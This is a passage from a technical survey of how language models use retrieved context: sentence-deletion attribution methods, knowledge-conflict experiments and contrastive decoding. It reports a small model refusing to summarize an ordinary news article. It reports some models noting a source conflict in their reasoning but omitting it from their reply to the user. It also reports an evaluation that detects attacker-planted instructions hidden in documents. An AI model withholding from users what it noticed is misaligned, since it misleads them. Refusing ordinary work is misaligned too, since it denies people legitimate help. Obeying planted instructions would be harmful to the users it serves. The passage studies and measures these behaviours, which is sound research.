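The test measures agreement with human judgement, which is an imperfect standard for which parts of the context a model used. Sarti and colleagues describe a passage in which a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris. The model refers to the royal pair as "elles", although French uses "ils" for a mixed group, and PECoRe traces the choice to the market women. In another translation, a rugby score of 26-00 becomes "26:00", apparently because an earlier sentence gives a time as 10:00. A human annotator would mark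 neither cue as a good reason for the translation. If the tracing is right, these cues caused the errors, yet the test would give a method a lower score for finding them.

PECoRe's threshold is also relative to each sentence. It will usually flag something, even when the context hardly changed the translation.

### Deleting sentences

Sensitivity to small changes only approximates the effect of removing a sentence. The direct test is to delete the sentence and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Doing this for each sentence in turn is called leave-one-out attribution. It needs one run per sentence and can't show how sentences jointly affect the answer.

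Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many sentences at once. Their method keeps each sentence with probability one half, computes the probability p of the original answer given whatever is left, and repeats this with, say, 32 random selections. It then fits a linear model:

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d,

where v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was deleted. The weight w_i is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the answer, which suits a linear model better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit.

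With 98 sentences and only 32 runs, an ordinary linear fit would have more unknowns than observations, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. This works if the answer depends on few sentences. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. They deleted the one, three or five top-ranked sentences and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell. They also added up the scores of the sentences in random selections and checked whether the sums ranked the selections in the same order as the answer's actual probabilities. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news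 summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, sensitivity scores, text similarity and the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Attention came close for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

These scores measure how much a sentence caused an answer, and a sentence can cause an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could find instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. It ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets had only about twenty examples each. In one failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was removed,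 so the sentence about the protester was probably the real cause.

Conversely, a sentence can support an answer without causing it, and ContextCite gives such a sentence a low score. The sentence about the Boeing 717's two engines is an example.

Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. Another problem arises when one part of an answer follows from another. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age depends on the document only through the birth year. When ContextCite deletes the source sentence from the document, the birth year remains in the preceding part of the answer, so the age may appear to have no source.

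### When two sentences state the same fact

Leave-one-out fails completely when the document repeats itself. Suppose the World Cup document has three sentences:

- A: "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022."
- B: "Its titles came in 1978, 1986 and 2022."
- C: "The team plays in blue and white."

Suppose also that either A or B is enough to raise the probability of "three" from 0.1 to 0.4, and that C has no effect. Deleting only A or only B changes nothing, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives every sentence a score of zero, although deleting A and B together lowers the log-probability of "three" by 1.39 nats.

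Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes both. The last column below shows a linear fit to the log-odds, without the LASSO penalty, converted back to probabilities.

| Sentences present, apart from C | Actual probability of "three" | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| A only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B only | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The fit gives A and B a weight of about 0.90 each and C a weight of zero. The weights add up to 1.79, exactly the change in log-odds from deleting both A and B. The fitted model still wrongly predicts that deleting A alone will matter, because it can't represent "A or B". Its predictions nevertheless rank the selections fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82, so a high rank correlation doesn't rule out redundancy.

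More copies make the problem worse. If five sentences state the fact, each one matters only when the other four are absent, which happens in one random selection in 16. Each weight falls to about 0.11, and together they account for less than a third of the true effect. All five are missing in one run out of 32 on average, so there is a 36% chance that the dependence never shows up in 32 runs. LASSO would shrink such small weights further. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear model to fail on repeated information, and advise leaving a few random deletions out of the fit to check its predictions.

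Repetition also weakens their evidence that few sentences matter. They counted a sentence as relevant only if deleting it alone changed the probability of the answer by a factor of at least two, so neither A nor B would count.

Shapley values average a sentence's contribution over every order in which the sentences could be added, so they would divide the effect equally among the copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a standard way of estimating Shapley values, but the sentences it identified were less influential than those ContextCite identified, especially with few runs.

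The opposite error occurs when an answer needs two sentences together. If one sentence gave the 1978 and 1986 wins and another gave the 2022 win, deleting either could remove the whole effect. Each sentence's leave-one-out score would then equal the whole effect, so the two scores would add up to twice the true total.

### Scoring a citation as a set

Testing a set of sentences together avoids part of the redundancy problem. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use this to improve the citations that a model attaches to its statements. For a statement r, a document C and a set of cited sentences E, they compute

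drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E),

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C).

The drop is large if the statement needs the cited sentences, and the hold is high if those sentences are enough by themselves. Adding the two cancels log p(r | C), which leaves the reward

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

In the invented document, with "three" as the statement, the values are:

| Cited sentences | Drop | Hold | Reward |
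|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| C | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

Unlike the drop, the hold can distinguish the useful citation A from the useless citation C. The reward is still higher for citing both copies, although a reader needs only one to check the claim, so it somewhat encourages longer citations.

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer the selected citations, so that it would produce good ones without extra sampling. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the citations supported the statements and whether they included irrelevant sentences, and combined the two judgements into an F1 score.

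| Method | Average F1 over five datasets | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Selecting the best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Training on the selected citations | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Training, then selecting | 79.1 | 94.7 |

Longer citations explain only part of the gain. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several documents, always choosing the longest candidate raised F1 from 64.1 to 65.1, while choosing by the reward raised it to 68.8. Choosing by the drop alone gave 66.6, and by the hold alone 67.0. In training, Chuang and colleagues had to add random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations so that length would not indicate which citation was preferred. Without this step, citations averaged 152.9 tokens and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the starting model's score.

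The reward measures what influenced the statement, but GPT-4o judged what supported it. The improvement shows that influence is a useful guide to support on these datasets, but not that the final citations list everything the model used.

Chuang and colleagues also report lower F1 for ContextCite than for SelfCite, at 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. That comparison favours SelfCite, which started from a model specially trained to cite, while ContextCite ranked every sentence for an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. A fairer test trained the ordinary model on ContextCite's citations, which gave an F1 of 65.7. Adding SelfCite's training and selection raised this to 71.5.

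Deleting part of the context can also produce training examples for answers rather than citations. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) randomly dropped some of the claims in a prompt and had a model write a new response from the rest. The original response fits the full list of claims and the new one fits the shortened list, so each can serve as the bad example for the other's prompt. After training that included such pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 for including all the supplied claims and no others rose from 69.1% to 91.0%, though part of that gain came from ordinary fine-tuning beforehand.

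### Reducing the number of runs

Leave-one-out deletes each sentence in turn, so longer documents need more runs. The news articles in the ContextCite experiments averaged 32 sentences, so leave-one-out needed about as many runs as ContextCite, which used 32. The Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, and the longest had 872. ContextCite's runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in an answer, but 32 extra runs is still too many for routine use.

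*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores with less computation. It can score large blocks of text before the sentences within them, or have a smaller model do some or all of the scoring. In one version, the small model discards the sentences it scores lowest, and the large model tests only the rest. Discarding more sentences saves more time but makes the scores less faithful. Even a perfect approximation would give repeated facts low scores, because exact leave-one-out does too. A small model may also need the document for facts that the large one has memorized.

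Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) do the deletions in advance in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Each of a language model's many attention heads assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens. For a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head of a small model attended to the three distances mentioned in the model's answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging over all heads mixes useful weights with irrelevant ones, which may explain why attention did so poorly for Phi-3-mini.

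Their method, AT2, instead learns how far to trust each head. It deletes random parts of the context in a set of training examples, records the effects on the answers, and fits one coefficient per head so that the weighted attention predicts those effects. For a new answer, the score of a sentence is

score = Σ θ_h × (attention of head h from the answer to the sentence),

where θ_h is the coefficient of head h. The model computes its attention weights while writing the answer anyway, so a new attribution needs no further deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that repeat the deletions for every answer, and was several times more efficient. Keeping only the parts of the context that it scored highly also improved answers on HotpotQA.

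AT2 needs access to the attention weights and a new set of coefficients for each model. It is trained on deletion effects, so it can make the same errors as deletion when facts are repeated or references are broken. But it can also score the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which is useful when the answer depends on the document only through an intermediate step, as the age depended on the birth year.

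## Which source wins when the context contradicts what the model learned?

Deleting a sentence from the context shows whether the model's answer depended on it. Researchers can also rewrite the sentence to support a different answer from the one the model learned, which creates a knowledge conflict. In early experiments, models often kept the answer they learned in training, while in later ones they nearly always gave the document's answer. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in the documents, questions and instructions.

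### Counting the answers

Most conflict experiments follow the steps that Longpre and colleagues used in 2021:

1. Collect questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or place, each with a document containing the answer.
2. Run the model with the unaltered document and keep the questions it answers correctly.
3. Replace every mention of the answer in the document with another entity.
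4. Run the model again and count the original, substituted and other answers.

In one example, Longpre and colleagues ask a model who you meet at the gates of heaven and give it a document altered to name the fashion designer Mary Quant. If the model still answers "Saint Peter", it hasn't copied that name from the document.

If p_o is the share of original answers and p_s the share of substituted ones, the memorization ratio is

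M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

The ratio leaves out all other answers. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, quote one of the 2021 results as 17% original and 47% substituted, which gives a ratio of 17/64, or 27%. The remaining 36% of answers matched neither. (Later summaries differ. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, says that models ignored the document about 47% of the time, but in Chen and colleagues' table 47% is the share that followed it.)

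Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of the other answers and found that the model had made up nearly half of them. For example, given a document saying that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another fifth of the 40 were the original or substituted answer in a different form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which exact match had missed.

The second step doesn't show that the model had memorized the answer, because it may have read the answer in the original document. Some of these "conflicts" may therefore involve no memory at all. Many later experimenters instead choose their questions by first running the model without context.

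### Readers that kept the trained answer

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time when the passage contradicted it. Models trained on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, did so up to 75% of the time.

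The Natural Questions reader kept its trained answers mainly on familiar material. Its memorization ratio was 29.5% on its own training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training data, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. Larger models also kept more trained answers. The ratio on familiar material rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

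The four kinds of substitution tested different things:

| Substitution | Replacement for "Saint Peter" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus: another answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | The ratios given above |
| Type swap: an answer of the wrong type | The United Nations | On familiar questions, at least 83% original answers when text replaced a number or date |
| Popularity: an entity of chosen fame | John Wayne | On familiar questions, the model adopted famous names more often |
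| Alias: another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | At least 15% other answers, although nothing contradicted memory |

The alias result suggests that editing a passage can disrupt a reader even when there is no conflict, so the editing itself probably caused some of the "other" answers in the corpus test.

Longpre and colleagues also found that the memorization ratio rose when they trained readers on less relevant passages, probably because a reader whose passages often lack the answer has to learn to answer without them. Adding passages with substituted answers to the training data cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6% and raised exact match on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers from 32.9% to 40.0%.

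### More passages, fluent evidence and real documents

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based reader that can read up to 100 passages at once, and replaced the answer in every passage. The table gives the memorization ratio on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
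| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

The middle row suggests that the low ratios result mainly from training, although Jeripity Venkata attributes them to the volume of evidence. A reader trained with 100 passages rarely answered from memory, even when the test supplied only one passage. The 100 passages contained the answer for nearly 90% of the training questions, so copying it usually worked. When Chen and colleagues altered only some of the passages, the readers tended to give the answer that matched their memory.

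Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that substituting a false answer into a document left the document incoherent. In one example, "London" replaced "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the American capital, but the sentence still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages supporting false answers. One describes Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France, with a royal palace and many museums.

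They first asked eight models to answer each question without context and to write out the background to their answer. They then showed each model its own background passage and dropped the question if its answer changed. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, most models easily gave up their remembered answers when all the evidence contradicted them. The table shows how the memorization ratio changed when some passages supported the remembered answer.

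| Passages supporting memory | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |

Xie and colleagues call the preference for supporting passages a confirmation bias. But once a passage states the remembered answer, the model can get that answer by reading, so the ratio no longer isolates memory. A model that had no memory and picked a passage at random would score 50% in the rows with equal evidence. GPT-4 scored above 50% in both rows, but ChatGPT scored below it with one passage on each side. Passage order also had a large effect. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last.

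The finding about fluent evidence has held up better. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the false answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points.

The documents in these experiments contained the false answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead took questions that a model had answered wrongly without context and supplied a real document with the right answer. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had caught malaria in 1873, and was then given a document stating that it was cholera. Across six datasets and three open models, the models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. This fits with Augenstein's conclusion that synthetic data exaggerate how often models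 reject their context.

Kortukov and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2021 results to their use of realistic documents. Their selection of questions may also have contributed, since context probably overrides a model's wrong answers more easily than its right ones.

A model that dropped its old answer did not always give the correct one. Llama 2 7B kept its old answer in an average of 1.6% of cases but gave a new wrong answer in 21.3%. When models did keep an old answer, it often appeared in the document. For example, when asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, one model kept its answer of Beyoncé, whom the document listed as a guest of the actual headliner, Coldplay. Depending on the dataset, Llama 2 7B's old answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents in cases where the model kept it, but in only 5% to 28% of all the documents.

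To test whether these appearances caused the errors, Kortukov and colleagues added the remembered answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, this raised retention for Llama 2 7B from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered correct answers from 90.3% to 77.3%. Some of the rise could come from having any extra candidate next to the question. Adding an unrelated name of the same type would test this. Masking the remembered answer where it already occurred reduced retention by only 1.8 points at most.

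### Right documents and wrong ones

A model that always copied the document would do perfectly on correction cases and fail every resistance case. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested both, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. They gave six models the original document and versions with answers that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. The results for three of the models were:

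| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only memory right:** kept memory | 32.7% | 58.5% | 20.8% |
| Took the document's answer | 60.8% | 31.3% | 52.9% |
| Neither | 6.5% | 10.2% | 26.3% |
| **Only the document right:** took its answer | 90.3% | 90.1% | 79.3% |
| Kept memory | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 5.6% | 5.7% | 16.6% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave the document's answer equally often when it was correct, but when it was wrong, GPT-4o gave it nearly twice as often as Claude Opus. A test with only correct documents would not have distinguished the two models. Llama 3 gave the document's wrong answer less often than GPT-4o did, but it also kept fewer right answers and gave many more that matched neither source, so its lower rate was not because it resisted wrong documents better.

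Models were less likely to follow a document when its value was implausible. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that dose, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The resistance figures above therefore depend on how many of the altered documents contained absurd values. If a larger share of the errors had been subtle, every model would probably have followed the wrong document more often.

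Models also took the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own, as measured by the probability they gave it without context. Wu and colleagues found that for each ten-point rise in that probability, the share of answers taken from the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

Wu and colleagues then chose between the two answers by comparing their average token probabilities, keeping the no-context answer if its average was higher. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3% on questions where at least one source was right. Models tend to give higher probabilities to answers they read in a document, so they also ranked each probability among others from the same kind of run and compared the ranks. This raised accuracy to 75.4%, but GPT-4o then kept a wrong remembered answer over a correct document about four times as often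 as before.

### Newer models and instructions

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about creative works. In the first version, the model saw one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", followed by the question. In the second, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The last three columns show how often the model gave the false answer.

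| Model | Right without context | False sentence alone | After its own answer | Asked for own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The order of the models changes from column to column. DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence least often after giving its own answer, but most often when asked for its own knowledge. In the version where it followed the false sentence 53.4% of the time, it kept its original answer in only about a fifth of its replies, and about a quarter matched neither answer.

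Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop in the fourth column to the model having committed to an answer. The prompt in that version also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could have lowered the rate by itself. Telling GPT-5.5 only what it had answered before, without the warning or a real earlier turn, left its rate at 98.2%.

Most prompts fall somewhere between "use only the document" and "use your own knowledge". Lai and Huang (2026) compared several of them in *FutureBench*, using 3,629 questions about dated news events. Each question had one passage supporting the right answer and another supporting a false one. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and asked for the answer it believed correct. The "Verify" prompt told the model to check the passage's reliability, then either answer from the passage or abstain.

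For events before the models' training cutoffs, Verify made the models give the planted false answer more often. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 42.7% under the baseline to 74.8% under Verify, and the rate for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. The models also did worse with true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it abstained.

The Verify prompt combines a check with a rule that gives the passage priority. Lai and Huang separated the effects of the two on 902 questions about events after the training cutoffs. The rule alone made models adopt more false answers, and switching from that prompt to Verify made them adopt fewer, so the rule seems to have caused the harm. On the older events, a prompt that warned about misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the answers that Verify had displaced,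 and changed accuracy on true passages by less than one point.

A model can also give the document's answer while mentioning that something is wrong with it, which would not show up in the rate at which models follow the document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all five could reliably answer without context. The models chose the document's answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose false claims are often blatant. Only about a third of the replies pointed out the conflict, and these were much more likely to keep the right answer.

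Gemini and the two open models mentioned a conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. When only the reasoning mentioned it, the reply alone would suggest that the model had missed the contradiction.

### What the model knew beforehand

The small models that never gave a book's true author when the context contained a false statement also could not recall the author without that statement. Fouilhé and colleagues' recall check also changes the interpretation of their other results.

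Across the 31 models tested, larger models gave the memorized answer more often (rank correlation 0.53). The correlation was about 0.8 for authors and company founders, which some small models could not recall at all. It was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, where models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the answers. Much of the apparent increase in resistance to context may therefore come from larger models knowing more facts.

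Lai and Huang's results for DeepSeek V3 show how much the mix of questions matters. Under the baseline prompt, the model adopted 79.9% of the planted answers about older events. The rate was 91.6% for questions it had failed to answer without context, which implies about 63% for those it had answered correctly. The overall rate would therefore rise with more obscure events and fall with more familiar ones, even if the rate for each kind of question stayed the same.

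The outcome also depends on how firmly the model learned its answer. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had given its own answer, it switched to the false one for 95.3% of Jeripity Venkata's least popular subjects but only 71.7% of the most popular. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same gap, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had hardly any. Fouilhé and colleagues used word frequency to estimate roughly how often a country occurs in training data. In their tests, 17 of 31 models kept the memorized capital more often for frequently mentioned countries. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, did not show this effect, possibly because it had seen even the rarer countries often enough.

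In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that context shifted models' answers less for facts that change over time or that people dispute than for facts with one fixed answer. Retrieval may therefore work least well for the facts that most need updating, while, as Augenstein points out, false documents easily override facts that never change.

They used a version of Du and colleagues' persuasion score, which complicates this conclusion because an uncertain model's answer distribution has less far to move. If a document raises the probability of its answer from 50% to 90%, the KL divergence is about 0.37 nats, compared with about 3.2 nats for a rise from 2% to 90%. Low scores for facts that change might therefore reflect uncertainty rather than resistance. If that were the main reason, scores should have been lower for questions on which the models' answers varied more. Jeripity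 Venkata reports that Marjanović and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (0.003).

Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect in PopQA, using the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits did not. However, PopQA mostly asks about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, and an entry can receive many edits without that fact changing.

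### What a following rate measures

Small changes in wording can reverse the result. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time in the question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". (Their abstract gives the largest swing as 80 points, but the full results include this 95-point swing.) Someone who tested only the question-and-answer format would have concluded that this model always follows its context.

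The text between the false statement and the question also affected the answers. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93% for Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat models expect, and allowed only ten tokens for the answer, so the swings might be smaller in an ordinary chat.

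The task also matters because it determines which source a model ought to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the knowledge the same and varied the task. Conflicts considerably reduced performance on tasks that needed a lot of knowledge but had little effect on those that needed little. In their results for GPT-5.2, quoted by Jeripity Venkata, a highly plausible contradiction lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7% on tasks that call for the model's own knowledge. Sun and colleagues also warn that a language model's own memory may bias it when it is used as a judge. This could affect conflict studies that rely on such judges, including those of Lai and Huang and of Luo and colleagues.

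Results for two closely related models show how much these choices can change the rate. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time in Jeripity Venkata's simplest test, but GPT-5.6 gave it only 20.4% of the time in the RAG-Stress trivia test. RAG-Stress used only questions the model could already answer and put the false claim in a longer passage. Jeripity Venkata also included questions the models could not answer, and supplied the false claim in a single sentence. The newer model may also be more resistant, but we can't tell from these two figures.

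A following rate is therefore the share of a particular set of conflicts in which a model gives the document's answer under a particular prompt. It doesn't measure how often the model follows documents in general. Comparing two rates is informative when only one thing differs between them, as when Lai and Huang changed the instruction but kept the model, questions and passages the same. A low rate doesn't show that the model relied on memory unless the experimenter also counts the answers that matched neither source.

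## How can the difference between the two runs steer a model towards its context?

When a document shifts the probabilities without changing the printed answer, as in the World Cup example, a decoding method can amplify the shift until the answer changes. The best-known such method is context-aware decoding (CAD), by Shi and colleagues, though several similar methods came before it.

### Replies that fit any message

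Early neural chatbots often replied "I don't know", whatever the message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) report that a chatbot trained on film subtitles, when asked "How old are you?", gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" a lower −1.64. "I don't know" is a common sentence that suits almost any question, so it scores well even when the message does little to prompt it.

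They therefore chose the reply T to a message S that maximized

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T),

where λ sets the penalty for replies that are probable without any message. With λ = 1, this is the PMI between message and reply, so the method became known as mutual-information decoding.

Grammatical sentences are also more probable than ungrammatical ones when the model is given no message, so the penalty sometimes caused the method to rank ungrammatical replies above grammatical ones. These errors tended to come late in long replies, and Li, Galley and colleagues reduced them by penalizing only the first few words.

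On film dialogue, four stock phrases made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies. The penalty roughly tripled the variety of words and raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the real replies, from 1.28 to 1.74. Asked "How much time do you have here?", the ordinary model replied "I don't know", while the new method produced "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." That reply depends more on the message but isn't better supported, because nothing in the message indicates how much time there is. Favouring replies that depend on the input makes a model more faithful only if the input contains the answer.

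### Coherence boosting

Whitammer and colleagues applied a similar contrast to long texts in 2021. (Older papers cite this work as Malkin et al., but its current record lists Whitammer, Wang and Jojic.) They ran one model on the full text and on only its last stretch, and combined the two distributions:

p_boosted ∝ p_full^(1+α) / p_short^α.

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum over the vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one.

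In the dialogue where Natasha is asked to repeat her name, the model gave "Natasha" a probability of 0.0042% with the short context and 1.7% with the full one. Mixing the two runs with α = 0.5 raised this to 20.5%, while "Alex" reached only 2.2%. The formula adds half of a token's PMI to its log-probability. For "Natasha" this is about 3.0 nats, which multiplies its probability by 20 before normalization and 12 after. Greedy decoding would now print the right name, but sampling would still produce something else about four times in five.

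Whitammer and colleagues suggest that models underuse distant text because of how they are trained. A model learns to predict tokens from contexts of every length, from a single token up to the maximum, and must use the same weights for all of them. Tokens that depend on distant text are also rare in training, whereas prompts usually contain early text that matters to the answer.

Boosting raised the accuracy of GPT-2 with 350 million parameters from 57.3% to 73.5% on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Holtzman and colleagues had proposed that PMI scoring works because of competition between different spellings of an answer. That can't explain this gain, because the model was choosing a single token from its whole vocabulary.

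Larger models needed less boosting. The best α in the formula above was 1.5 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.25 for the largest GPT-3.

### Contrasting a large model with a small one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compared two models instead of two contexts. They subtracted the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" in the same family, such as OPT models with 125 million and 13 billion parameters:

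score(y) = log p_expert(y) − log p_amateur(y).

Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so subtracting a small model's word scores from a large model's should reduce these faults in the large model's text.

The score alone picks absurd tokens. In one example, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities were tiny, but their ratio was large enough to give the token the highest score in the vocabulary. The score also underrates tokens that are easy to predict. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the correct ending of "unicorn" scored almost zero.

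A plausibility cut-off corrects both errors. The method considers only tokens that satisfy

p_expert(y) ≥ 0.1 × the expert's highest token probability.

The cut-off excludes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate after "unic". Removing it lowered a measure of similarity to human writing from 0.92 to 0.01.

If both models are given the same text, the score measures the effect of model size rather than the effect of the context. A larger model may keep to the topic better, but it has also memorized more facts. Contrastive decoding could therefore boost an answer that only the larger model has memorized, even when a document contradicts it.

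The main experiments blurred this distinction because the amateur saw only the last token of the prompt. When Li, Holtzman and colleagues gave the amateur the whole prompt, human judges found the last-token version more coherent in 42.4% of comparisons and the whole-prompt version more coherent in 40.4%, so the difference in context seems to have contributed little. Using the same model in both roles, with a shorter context in one, again gives mutual-information decoding.

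### From PMI to context-aware decoding

CAD also uses one model twice, but removes the document entirely from the second run. It starts from p_full and multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of α times its PMI:

p_CAD(y) ∝ p_full(y) × [p_full(y) / p_none(y)]^α.

Taking logarithms gives

log p_CAD(y) = (1 + α) log p_full(y) − α log p_none(y) − constant.

Each log-probability is the token's logit minus a term that is the same for every token in that run. These terms can join the constant, which leaves

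p_CAD = softmax[(1 + α) z_full − α z_none].

The program appends each token it picks to both inputs.

In the World Cup example with α = 1, the products before normalization are 0.4 × (0.4/0.1) = 1.6 for "three", 0.5 × (0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.31 for "two" and 0.1 for everything else. Dividing by their sum, about 2.01, gives the third row below.

| Contrast strength α | "two" | "three" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
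| 0 (ordinary decoding) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The log-odds of "three" against "two" are −0.22 + 1.86α, where 1.86 is the difference between their PMI values. "Three" becomes more likely than "two" once α exceeds about 0.12. If the document had not changed the probabilities, CAD would not change them either, whatever the value of α.

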